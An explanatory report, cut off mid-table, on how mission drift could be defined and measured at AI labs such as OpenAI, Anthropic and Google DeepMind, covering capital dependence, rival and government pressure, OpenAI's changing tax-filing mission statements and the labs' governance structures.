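# Mission drift at AI labs under defence and commercial pressure, and how to measure it by the end of 2028

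## What is mission drift, and what missions do AI labs have?

Mission drift is a lasting change in what an organisation does that departs from its publicly stated purpose. The term comes from research on charities and social enterprises, which are businesses that try to solve a social problem by selling something. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because several leading AI developers, or labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publicly promise to develop the technology safely and for everyone's benefit. All three also sell to businesses and governments, including armed forces, and need money from investors or a rich parent company to train their models. People disagree about whether the labs have drifted, partly because they disagree about what the word means.

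### Two ways to define drift

The older literature treats mission drift as a fault. *Safeguarding Purpose Integrity in Social Enterprises*, a paper on how these businesses combine social and commercial values, reports that earlier research saw drift as a loss of focus on social impact under commercial pressure. The standard case is a microfinance lender that sets out to serve the poor and moves on to wealthier borrowers. In *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, Cornforth (2014) describes two types of defence. An organisation can keep its commercial and social activities in separate parts, or it can integrate them by selecting people carefully and making compromises. *From mission drift to practice drift* (2025) describes drift that grows out of tensions and that people inside the organisation do not intend, notice or want.

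The management paper *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) defines mission drift differently, as a perceived discontinuity between an organisation's actions and its image, meaning what outsiders take to be central and distinctive about it. Outsiders form that image from mission statements and consistent past behaviour, and they may see drift when the organisation departs from that pattern. On this definition any firm can drift, and drift can be good for the firm. Outsiders judge separately whether the organisation is still true to itself (authenticity) and whether it is keeping up with the world around it (responsiveness). The video-rental chain Blockbuster looked unresponsive because it stuck to its business model and launched online rental only in 2004, seven years after Netflix was founded.

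Grimes and colleagues classify the changes that prompt these judgements by how coordinated they are and by whether they are core or peripheral. A change is coordinated to the degree that leaders design and oversee it. Google's moves into robotics, biotechnology and artificial intelligence were coordinated, and audiences saw them as deliberate additions to a search company. General Motors, by contrast, let its brand managers stretch their own policies, so Chevrolet sold some cars for more than Cadillac, the group's premium brand, and the brands lost their meaning. Core changes alter what an organisation offers and whom it mainly serves, while peripheral changes affect things like supply chains and administration. The theory predicts that coordination makes a change look less inauthentic and that a core change makes the organisation look more responsive.

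It also predicts when each sort of change occurs. Leaders who pay close attention to conflicting demands tend to make coordinated changes. Organisations make core changes most often when they have very little money to spare and so depend on outsiders, or when they have a great deal and grow undisciplined.

The theory predicts that outsiders would judge an AI lab fairly mildly if its board announced that armed forces would become one of its main groups of customers, because the change is both core and coordinated. They would judge another lab more harshly if they noticed that its safety testing had shrunk a little with each hurried release, without any decision to shrink it. These reactions don't measure how far either lab has moved from its promise.

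Organisations also try to manage these perceptions, which Grimes and colleagues call "mission work". They expect organisations to start with communication, by playing down a change, justifying it as part of the old mission, or restating the mission broadly enough to cover the new activity. They expect changes in governance only if communication fails. A lab could therefore eliminate perceived drift without changing what it does. This is a good reason to define drift by conduct when measuring it, and to treat public perception as evidence at most. Grimes and colleagues themselves suggest that researchers measure how far actions diverge from published mission statements. They leave open whether drift that helps an organisation also helps society. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Drifting effectively* (2019), a summary of the research for general readers, Grimes adds that the study does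 not recommend drift for its own sake.

### The objection that "mission" comes first

Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, objected that Grimes and colleagues treat each organisation as having one clear purpose that everyone accepts, whereas nearly all organisations pursue several. They distinguished three arrangements: a singular mission; segregated missions, each in its own operating unit; and integrated missions, which the organisation tries to join into a coherent whole.

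Drift is fairly easy to recognise when an organisation has a single mission. In a segregated organisation, one group can see a change as faithful to the mission while another sees it as a betrayal. In an integrated organisation, there is no obvious standard for judging drift. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues give the example of a nanotechnology start-up that puts more effort into scientific research, which may be drifting away from commercial work or investing in later commercial success. Whether this counts as drift depends on whether one accepts the firm's account of how its goals support each other.

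They objected that earlier research had treated drift as slow and unintended, often visible only in retrospect, and that including deliberate change makes it hard to tell drift from ordinary strategy. They also doubted that audiences react more mildly to deliberate change, and cited research in which audiences punish clear, intentional departures more than accidental ones. The two camps therefore disagree about whether the public would judge an AI lab more or less harshly for announcing a move into defence than for drifting into it.

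In *Beyond hybridity* (2020), Grimes, Williams and Zhao replied that their 2019 article had already dealt with the main criticism. They traced this criticism to research on "hybrid" organisations, which separates organisations with one purpose, such as profit, from those with two or more. They argued that this division is the wrong place to start because all organisations have complex values. The reply has some force, because the 2019 article does describe mission statements as expressing a broad set of purposes and treats conflict between values as the origin of drift. But in practice, anyone who claims that a lab has drifted still has to name the purpose it has moved away from, and the labs have more than one.

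### The labs and what they have promised

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to its Charter, its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity. OpenAI says its primary duty is to humanity, and it promises to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". Its most specific promise is to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

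OpenAI says in the same Charter that it expects to need substantial resources and has to work at the cutting edge of AI to be effective. Raising money and building stronger models are therefore not departures from the mission in themselves. This is what Varendh-Mansson and colleagues call an integrated mission. A theory links its parts, namely that money and technical leadership serve safety and broad benefit.

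OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes this form as requiring the company to advance its mission and consider the interests of all stakeholders. *Built to benefit everyone* states that the company has the same mission as the nonprofit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation. The duty to balance leaves directors considerable discretion, but OpenAI has accepted a stricter rule for decisions about safety and security. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions, the most important of which requires directors to consider only the mission when making those decisions. An earlier Not For Private Gain assessment noted that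 the Foundation can halt the release of a model. If records of the decisions became public, an outsider could check for a breach of these terms far more easily than for a failure to benefit all of humanity.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in 2021. It is also a public benefit corporation, according to a news report reproduced on Longterm Wiki. Its stated purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. It is part of Google and has no outside shareholders of its own, so it can keep its promises only as far as Google allows. Google also has purposes besides DeepMind's, which brings the arrangement closer to segregated missions.

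These three labs are mission-driven, in that each has published a commitment to safety or public benefit that outsiders can check its conduct against. Their mission statements are too broad to be much of a test on their own, but their usage policies and safety frameworks contain more definite promises. A usage policy is a developer's published rules on what customers may do with its models, and it may forbid, for example, certain kinds of surveillance or weapons work. A safety framework is a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, so that a model able to help with a serious cyberattack, for example, needs stronger protection before release. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework.

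Keeping a commitment is most informative when it requires a sacrifice. A costly action is a lab's choice to give up revenue, time or access to keep a commitment. OpenAI would take a costly action if it stopped competing with a rival under the Charter's clause. Publishing another statement of values requires almost no sacrifice, so a lab that had drifted could do it as easily as one that had not.

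Meta and xAI serve as comparison labs because they have no founding commitment of this kind. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that Facebook, which Meta owns, set out to make the world more open and connected. Grimes and colleagues use the company as an example of drift because it gave phone makers access to large amounts of users' personal data, but its mission contains no promise about the safety of AI. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, describes its aim as understanding the universe. If all five developers start selling to armed forces within a couple of years of each other, the cause is probably something common to the industry. A mission-driven lab that had promised not to sell to them would still have broken its promise, but the comparison would show that the promise had made little difference.

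### Drift and adaptation

Adaptation is a change in what an organisation does that still serves its claimed purpose under new conditions. From outside, it can look the same as drift. In its Charter, written when it published most of its AI research, OpenAI warned that safety and security concerns would reduce publication in future. If OpenAI withholds a paper because the method would help someone build a weapon, it is adapting as it said it would. If it withholds the paper to keep the method from competitors, the case for drift is stronger, though OpenAI could still argue that technical leadership serves its mission.

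A lab that believes its own leadership makes the world safer can use that argument to defend nearly every commercial step as adaptation, because almost any contract brings in money that can pay for research. The belief may be correct, but if no conduct could count against it, it cannot help distinguish a lab that has adapted from one that has drifted. A claim of adaptation is more credible when the lab can point to a condition that really changed, said in advance how it would respond, and keeps the parts of the commitment that the new condition does not affect.

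Several labs have changed the wording of their missions over the years. If a lab rewrites its mission to match its new conduct, a reader who sees only the latest version will find no drift. An assessment should therefore compare conduct after a given date with the text in force on that date, and record any later revision as a separate change.

### Defence, profit and safety effort

People who say an AI lab has drifted may mean that it has moved towards defence, that it has moved towards profit, or that it puts less effort into safety. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false.

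Suppose a lab signs its first military contract and in the same year raises its safety spending from $40 million to $60 million. It has moved towards defence, but whether that counts as mission drift depends on what it had promised. If it had ruled out military work, it has broken its word. If it had made a general commitment to benefit humanity, the contract alone doesn't settle the question, because the answer also depends on what the armed forces do with the model and under what limits. A defence official may argue that a democratic country's security is itself a public benefit, and a critic may answer that the same tools will help to kill people or to concentrate power.

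The contract is not proof of a move towards profit either. It may be small compared with the lab's civilian sales, or the lab may have accepted it out of conviction despite losing money on it. Evidence of such a move would be decisions in which the lab chose revenue over its mission when the two conflicted.

Suppose a lab's annual safety spending rises from $40 million to $60 million while its total spending grows from $400 million to $1 billion. Safety spending has gone up by half, but its share of the total has fallen from 10 per cent to 6 per cent. Both figures are accurate, so a defender of the lab could cite the first and a critic the second. Neither figure shows whether the money bought better tests or just more expensive computing. A lab could also turn away every military customer and still halve its testing time to release a consumer product before a rival.

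## How can investors, rivals and governments move a lab from its mission?

A lab can drift from its mission for at least four reasons. It needs capital to buy computing power, rivals may take the business it declines, governments can reward or punish it, and its staff and rules change. These pressures affect different decisions and can add up. For example, a lab that owes its suppliers billions of dollars every month has more to lose when a government frightens off its customers.

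### Capital for computing power

Leading AI models need very large numbers of specialised chips, which labs often rent from bigger technology companies. Resource dependence theory, a standard account of power between organisations, explains how this can affect a lab's mission. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) argues that outsiders gain influence over an organisation by controlling things it needs. Dependence is strongest when the resource is important, the supplier is free to decide who gets it, and there are few alternatives.

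OpenAI's early reliance on Microsoft fits this description. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, a large part of Microsoft's investment was probably cloud computing credits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in 2023 that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse the company's work.

Anthropic's obligations are now much larger. On 26 October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company needs before selling shares to the public. It has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It will also spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the rival developer also known as xAI, over terms that run into 2029. Payments to SpaceXAI should reach about $3.1 billion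 a month in December 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, or about $2.7 billion a month. It rose to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, so the December payment would equal a little over half of that quarter's average monthly revenue. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

Commitments on this scale mainly affect decisions about timing. If Anthropic held back a new model for three months, its existing models would keep earning money, but it would still owe SpaceXAI about $9.3 billion for that period. The need for capital can also change a lab's legal form. OpenAI initially relied on donations, and its founders added for-profit companies after concluding that they could not compete without far more money.

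Investors can also move a company from its mission without asking it to change, a process the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". A bidder offers a high price for a public company, planning to raise profits by dropping its social commitments. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, so even those who care about the commitments sell. Directors who expect such a bid drop the commitments first to stay in control.

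The chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against pressure from shareholders, but not from employees and suppliers who own equity. These groups also want profits, and they can bring the company to a halt. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to the whole staff. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board reinstated him within days. The employees had a lot of money at stake, since a share sale three months later valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter offers its account as speculation, and employees may also have trusted Altman or thought that the board had handled the dismissal badly.

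The main legal defence is to give people who don't answer to investors the power to overrule them. Fried and Reiter (2026) call such people mission guardians in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's business. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to choose most of the company's board, but a large enough majority of stockholders can abolish the trust, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". They approve of this because they think unchecked guardians can damage the mission as well as the investors. They argue that OpenAI's board may have made the company less safe in 2023, since several safety-minded researchers later left to found competitors. They identify only three firms that have had such guardians, so there is little evidence either way.

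Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg rank the two labs differently in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). They see OpenAI's structure as more favourable to profit because the Foundation can receive money from the business and spend it on charity. Its directors can therefore describe a Pentagon contract as income for good causes. Anthropic's trust has no such use for profits, so its directors have less room to make that argument. Eldar and Ørberg focus on the reasons directors have to refuse a contract, whereas Fried and Reiter focus on who has the power to refuse it. Even complete power to refuse offers little protection if almost any profitable contract counts as serving the mission.

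Cash is a simpler defence. By thezvi's figures, Anthropic has about $131 billion in hand, enough to cover the SpaceXAI payments for three and a half years but only about a sixth of its total commitments.

### Rivals

Competition affects how fast a lab develops its models and whether it turns customers away. Refusing a customer costs the lab revenue and may prevent nothing if a rival supplies the same service. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that OpenAI announced a deal for classified military networks hours after the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic.

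*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models how fast labs choose to go. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to put into research, and those that arrive sooner can expect more of a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any one lab destroys the long-term stake of all of them. Each lab therefore gains from going faster but bears only part of the added danger, so all of them go faster than they would under a common rule.

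With the numbers chosen in the paper, the risk of catastrophe is 75.0 per cent when the labs race and 4.1 per cent when they coordinate. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the risk from racing only to 53.6 per cent. These figures are not forecasts, because they depend on assumptions such as racing labs putting half their computing power into research. They are more useful for comparing remedies, and within the model a rule about pace reduces risk far more than a rule about safety spending. Labs would also slow to the coordinated pace if each published its findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. Neither a pace rule nor a spending rule is in place. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed in September 2026, has no penalties and does not deal with speed.

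Experimental evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game of at least five rounds. After the fifth, each further round had a one in five chance of being the last. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but increased their own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

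The experiment did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In further analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also made Unsafe choices more likely, but this result was weaker and was statistically significant only when the analysis included players' first moves.

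The finding about opponents fits the idea that labs copy each other's shortcuts. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after their main predictions had failed, so it needs a new test. The players also bore the risk themselves, whereas a careless lab can harm people who have no part in the race.

### Governments

A government can offer a lab contracts or exclude it from them, use compulsory powers, and control exports. The lab's decision most exposed to this pressure is what its usage policy allows military customers to do.

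Resource dependence theory also helps explain government pressure, and Pfeffer and Salancik used American defence contractors as a case study of government control. A lab may hardly need the government's money, but it does need permission to sell. Only the US government can grant a US export licence, and officials have wide discretion over who counts as a security risk. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched them off for all its customers to be sure of complying, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It restored them after the restrictions ended.

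Governments can also compel companies by law. The Defense Production Act allows a US president to make companies put government orders first. It is much less clear that the act could force a developer to retrain a model or give up a usage rule, but the threat of invoking it can still influence a negotiation.

Defence officials have a reasonable case for using some of this leverage. No buyer has to accept terms it dislikes, and officials can argue that laws made by elected representatives, rather than a software supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a tool. The case is weaker when the penalty extends to the supplier's other customers. Government pressure can also help a lab keep to its mission, for instance if an export rule delays a model that is dangerous to release.

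Courts are the most direct check on government pressure. Anthropic sued in March 2026 to have its supply-chain risk designation removed (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*, 2026). Having many civilian customers also helps, unless they are defence contractors, who might stop buying for fear of losing their own government work.

### Staff and rules

A lab can also change without new demands from outside. If researchers who worry about safety leave and their replacements care more about growth, the lab may favour growth in its next close decision. After the 2023 crisis, most of the OpenAI directors who had dismissed Altman left the board, and their successors came mostly from senior positions in government and technology companies.

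Rules can shift in a similar way. Suppose a lab forbids "surveillance of citizens". Its lawyers first decide that analysing data a customer has bought is not surveillance, and later that the rule covers only unlawful surveillance. The published text has not changed, but the lab now accepts contracts it would once have refused. Because staff may see each step as a sensible clarification, reinterpretation is the channel most likely to produce the unnoticed drift described in the research on social enterprises.

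*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) is a comparative case study of responsible AI under competitive pressure at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. "Ethics suppression" means that a company keeps its formal ethics reviews but the reviewers lose influence over decisions. Frimpong hand-coded corporate policies, public statements, journalism and academic work on five points: the company's ethics structures, their authority, the competitive pressure on the company, the ability of staff to escalate concerns, and the outcome. He concluded that ethics oversight at all four companies was visible but had limited power when there was pressure to release products.

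The study's design cannot show that competition caused this. Frimpong chose companies that already had public governance disputes and faced strong competition, so he had no calmer company to compare them with. He worked alone and, as he acknowledges, without interviews or internal records. He counts Microsoft as part of the pattern, although the evidence from the company includes little visible conflict. Google's best-known disputes, over the dismissals of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, took place before ChatGPT set off the present race. The study leaves out Anthropic and treats Google as a whole instead of examining DeepMind.

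It is still useful as a checklist. Frimpong recommends checking whether safety reviewers can delay a release, whom they report to, and whether they have a guaranteed minimum time for testing. Such safeguards are also the most plausible defences against drift from within, because they give reviewers a power that others would have to take away openly. The similar pattern at Meta, a comparison lab, also hints at an industry-wide cause.

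### What a defence contract is worth

In February 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. Its Pentagon contract had a ceiling of $200 million. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full amount in a single year, it would have come to about 1.4 per cent of that revenue:

$200 million ÷ $14,000 million = 0.014

If the $200 million had been spread over two years, the share would have been 0.7 per cent. By the third quarter of 2026, the full $200 million equalled about 1.2 per cent of quarterly revenue.

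Being excluded could cost much more. In court filings quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from defence work were at risk. He said the loss across the whole business could reach "multiple billions of dollars", depending on how cautiously customers interpreted the government's actions. A loss of $2 billion would be ten times the contract's ceiling. Rao was trying to persuade a court that the harm was serious. Anthropic's revenue later grew quickly, though it might have grown faster without the dispute.

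A simple model shows how these amounts could affect a decision. A lab keeps a restriction if

V > C + E

where V is the value it places on the restriction, C is the value of the contract, and E is the expected cost of exclusion. All the figures that follow are invented for illustration. Let V be $1 billion and C be $200 million. Suppose that refusing brings a 20 per cent chance of exclusion, which would cost $3 billion, so that E is $600 million. The lab keeps the restriction, because $1 billion is more than $800 million.

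If a rival accepts the work and supplies the same service, V loses the part that comes from the harm the restriction prevents. The rest, which includes customers' trust, staff loyalty and the lab's wish not to take part itself, doesn't depend on the rival. Suppose the harm prevented accounts for $700 million of V and the rest for $300 million.

| Situation | Value of the restriction | Contract plus expected exclusion | Lab's choice |
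|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, no threat of exclusion | $1,000 million | $200 million | Keeps it |
| No rival, threat of exclusion | $1,000 million | $800 million | Keeps it |
| Rival accepts, no threat of exclusion | $300 million | $200 million | Keeps it |
| Rival accepts, threat of exclusion | $300 million | $800 million | Drops it |

With these numbers, the lab changes its choice only when it faces both the rival and the threat of exclusion. Under that threat, it drops the restriction once it thinks the rival is more than about 29 per cent likely to accept. A rival may also make the threat more likely, because the government can exclude one supplier and still get what it wants from the other.

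If two labs have the same values and face the same threat when a customer asks them to drop a restriction, each will do what it expects the other to do. A credible joint commitment to refuse could therefore preserve the restriction without either lab caring about it more, though competition law may prevent them from agreeing to turn down a customer.

Anthropic refused even though a rival was ready to accept. Under the model, either it valued the restrictions highly whatever its rivals did, or it underestimated how likely or damaging exclusion would be. A public refusal can also bring in business. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after the dispute, according to Axios, although downloads do not measure revenue.

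The model leaves out repeated negotiations, in which a lab that gives in once shows the buyer that threats work. The model also assumes that a lab will drop any commitment if the offer or threat is large enough, but some people at a lab may refuse certain work regardless.

The direct revenue from a contract of this size is therefore unlikely to move a lab. Exclusion matters more, especially when a rival is available to take the lab's place, and the need for capital adds to the pressure. Rao warned that the government's actions could weaken investors' confidence in Anthropic, which would be a serious problem for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments. Defence revenue is a poor measure of government pressure, because a lab could change its usage policy under heavy pressure while that revenue stayed close to zero.

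### Does safety need commercial success?

The labs argue that commercial success serves their mission. In their view, only developers at the frontier can study the most capable models, set safety practices for others to copy, and speak with authority when governments write rules. Leading models cost so much, they argue, that a developer needs large revenues to stay at the frontier, and a lab that slows down alone gives up its place to a rival that may be less careful. On thezvi's reading of its share filing, Anthropic supports pacing AI development across the industry but will not slow down by itself.

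The race experiment modestly supports the argument, since players who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often. A lead may let a lab be more careful. But the players who won had generally chosen Unsafe more often than those who lost, so some of them may have gained their lead by taking risks.

Critics answer that labs trying to stay in front create much of the danger they say they want to manage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that adding labs to the race increases total risk in its calibrated cases. This counts against founding another lab to make the race safer, though the result may not hold if the new lab changes how the others behave. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Axios that the companies were to blame for the race. He said they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into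 law but had instead held up regulation for years.

Evidence about influence would help decide between them. If Meta or xAI adopted an expensive safeguard soon after a mission-driven lab did, without a law or customer requiring it, that would support the labs' argument. The support would be weaker if the rivals published a similar policy but released their models just as quickly. A lab's political record also matters, particularly whether it supports binding rules that would cost it money.

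The most direct evidence on whether commercial success helps a lab act safely would come from a lab that was clearly ahead. In its revised safety policy, Anthropic promises to delay dangerous models only while it believes it has a significant lead, a condition it added while competition was growing. If it had such a lead and used some of it for longer testing when a model looked dangerous, its commercial success would have contributed to safety. If it released the model on the usual schedule, the argument that commercial success helps safety would have failed where it should be strongest. Because the promise depends on Anthropic's own view of its position, outsiders would need an independent measure of who was ahead at the time.

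## How have the labs' mission statements and legal structures changed?

OpenAI has changed the mission statement in its US tax filings five times since 2016. Over the same period it went from a non-profit to a group whose investors can earn unlimited profits. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 under rules that leave control with its founders and an independent trust. Google DeepMind has no separate legally binding mission, and xAI reportedly gave up a legal duty to the public. These changes are fairly easy to document, but a lab's wording and its conduct can change independently.

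### OpenAI's mission in its tax filings

US charities describe their mission each year in a public tax return called Form 990. The tax authority can use the description to judge whether a charity should keep its tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison extracted OpenAI's wording for every tax year from 2016 to 2024. The table shows which years contain the most important phrases.

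| Tax year | "Openly share" | "Safe AI technology" | "Safely" | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2017 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2018 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2019 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2020 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2021 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2022 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 | No | No | No | No |

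In its 2016 mission statement, OpenAI said it wanted to help the world build safe AI, work as part of a larger community and openly share its plans and capabilities. It dropped the sentence about community and sharing in 2018. It had already said in its Charter, published that April, that it expected to publish less. In 2020 it shortened "humanity as a whole" to "humanity".

The 2021 revision attracted less attention than the later ones but changed more of the substance. OpenAI's stated aim changed from helping the world build safe AI to building general-purpose AI itself, and it now said it would "develop and responsibly deploy" that AI. The new wording followed a change in what OpenAI did. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 had already reported giving selected outside developers access to its GPT-3 language model.

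In 2022, OpenAI added "safely" to its mission statement, making its mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". It kept that text in 2023. In the 2024 return, it replaced the whole statement with one sentence: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), published in Fortune, wrongly states that every filing before 2024 contained "safely". Of the texts it lists, only those from 2022 and 2023 contain that word. The filings from 2016 to 2021 contain "safe AI technology", so 2024 was still the first year the mission statement did not mention safety. The headline's count is also one too high, because six different texts make five changes.

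The phrase about financial return shows the risk of relying on mission statements. OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019 but kept calling itself "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" for five more tax years. Its 2020 tax return uses the phrase on the first page and describes OpenAI's control of "a capped-profit company" on the second. OpenAI could defend this by saying that the non-profit itself owed investors nothing. But using the mission statement to date OpenAI's commercial turn would place it five years too late.

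The tax years on the forms can also be misleading. Sam Altman signed OpenAI's 2023 return, which has the longer mission, in November 2024. He signed the 2024 return, which has the new sentence, on 17 November 2025, a few weeks after the company restructured. The new sentence therefore reflects how OpenAI described its mission in late 2025.

### Two readings of the new sentence

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who studies the accountability of non-profits, drew attention to the deletion. He argues in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* that it signals a higher priority for profits than for safety. He notes that it coincided with the restructuring and with several lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's products had caused serious harm, including deaths. He also cites a report that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team. He worries that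 people will find it hard to hold the boards of the non-profit and the business accountable for safety if neither organisation's mission mentions it.

OpenAI's defenders can answer that the sentence has almost the same wording as the mission in the 2018 Charter, which OpenAI adopted before it had any profit-making arm. According to Gioino, OpenAI said that it had rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". In the 2024 return's account of the year's work, OpenAI still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" when it explains why it formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024.

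The deletion is weak evidence of a new intention, because OpenAI had for years used the Charter's shorter mission statement alongside the longer one and has now kept the shorter one. Removing "unconstrained" arguably made the tax return more accurate, since investors had expected profits since 2019.

Ebrahim's point about accountability is harder to answer. The Charter follows the mission sentence with specific promises about safety, which the tax return omits. As the first section explained, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. If the mission doesn't mention safety, a director could argue that releasing a useful model quickly is the best way to benefit humanity. The rule still keeps shareholders' returns out of the decision, but it gives less guidance on how much risk is acceptable.

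### From non-profit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI was purely a non-profit from 2015 until 2019, when it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024. It was entitled to part of the profits, up to 100 times its initial investment, but had no seat on the non-profit's board. The cap was based on the idea that returns beyond a certain point should serve the mission.

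In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the investment into debt unless it became a more conventional company with no cap on profits. This is a clear case of the dependence on capital described in the previous section. In October 2025 OpenAI reached agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and its business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. Two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment.

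The non-profit Foundation owns about a quarter of the business but appoints its whole board. It gave up most of its claim on future profits, along with the cap that limited everyone else's claim. Ebrahim writes that it gave up nearly three-quarters of its control, which confuses ownership with control. Ebrahim contrasts the Foundation's share with the case of Health Net, a Californian health insurer that became a for-profit company in 1992. Regulators there required 80 per cent of the equity to go to a separate charitable foundation.

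Before 2025 the Foundation's main task was to govern the business. Its charitable plans begin with a $25 billion commitment to health programmes, disease research and work on resilience to AI, Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg report in Bloomberg Government. The previous section described these plans as a reason for the Foundation to want profits.

### Who can hold OpenAI to the agreements

OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, and Delaware's attorney general endorsed it. Under the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require changes to protect the public and can stop a release. The memorandum also includes the mission-only rule for the business's directors.

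Ebrahim identifies the overlap between the two boards as the weakness. When he wrote in early 2026, all but one of the directors served on both. A committee that halted a product would therefore be overruling a business directed by its members' own colleagues. Those colleagues may be conscientious, but the arrangement depends on that more than the formal division into two boards suggests.

Outside the company, the attorneys general, who supervise charities and their assets, are the main enforcers of the mission. Voters elect both, so how hard they enforce it may depend on who holds the office. ChatGPT users and the public, whom the mission is meant to benefit, have no general right to enforce it. Under Delaware law, stockholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, but in a private company the plaintiffs need at least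 2 per cent of the shares. Microsoft could bring such a case against OpenAI, but its financial interest lies in higher profits.

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned the non-profit purpose for which he had given money. He also ran a competitor, xAI, so he stood to gain if OpenAI had trouble raising capital. In March 2025 a federal judge declined to block the conversion before a trial, and OpenAI completed it that October while the case was still open. The attorneys general set the conditions on the restructuring.

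### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to choose directors who would not answer to investors. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. In late 2023 it elected one of Anthropic's five directors, and that number was due to rise to three, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Anthropic said at the time that the trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee.

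This is still the case, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which draws on Anthropic's prospectus. The trust can now elect and remove a majority of the board, but to remove the chief executive, Dario Amodei, it would have to install directors willing to dismiss him. OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman in 2023 suggests that those directors would also need the staff's support.

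Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate votes from profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
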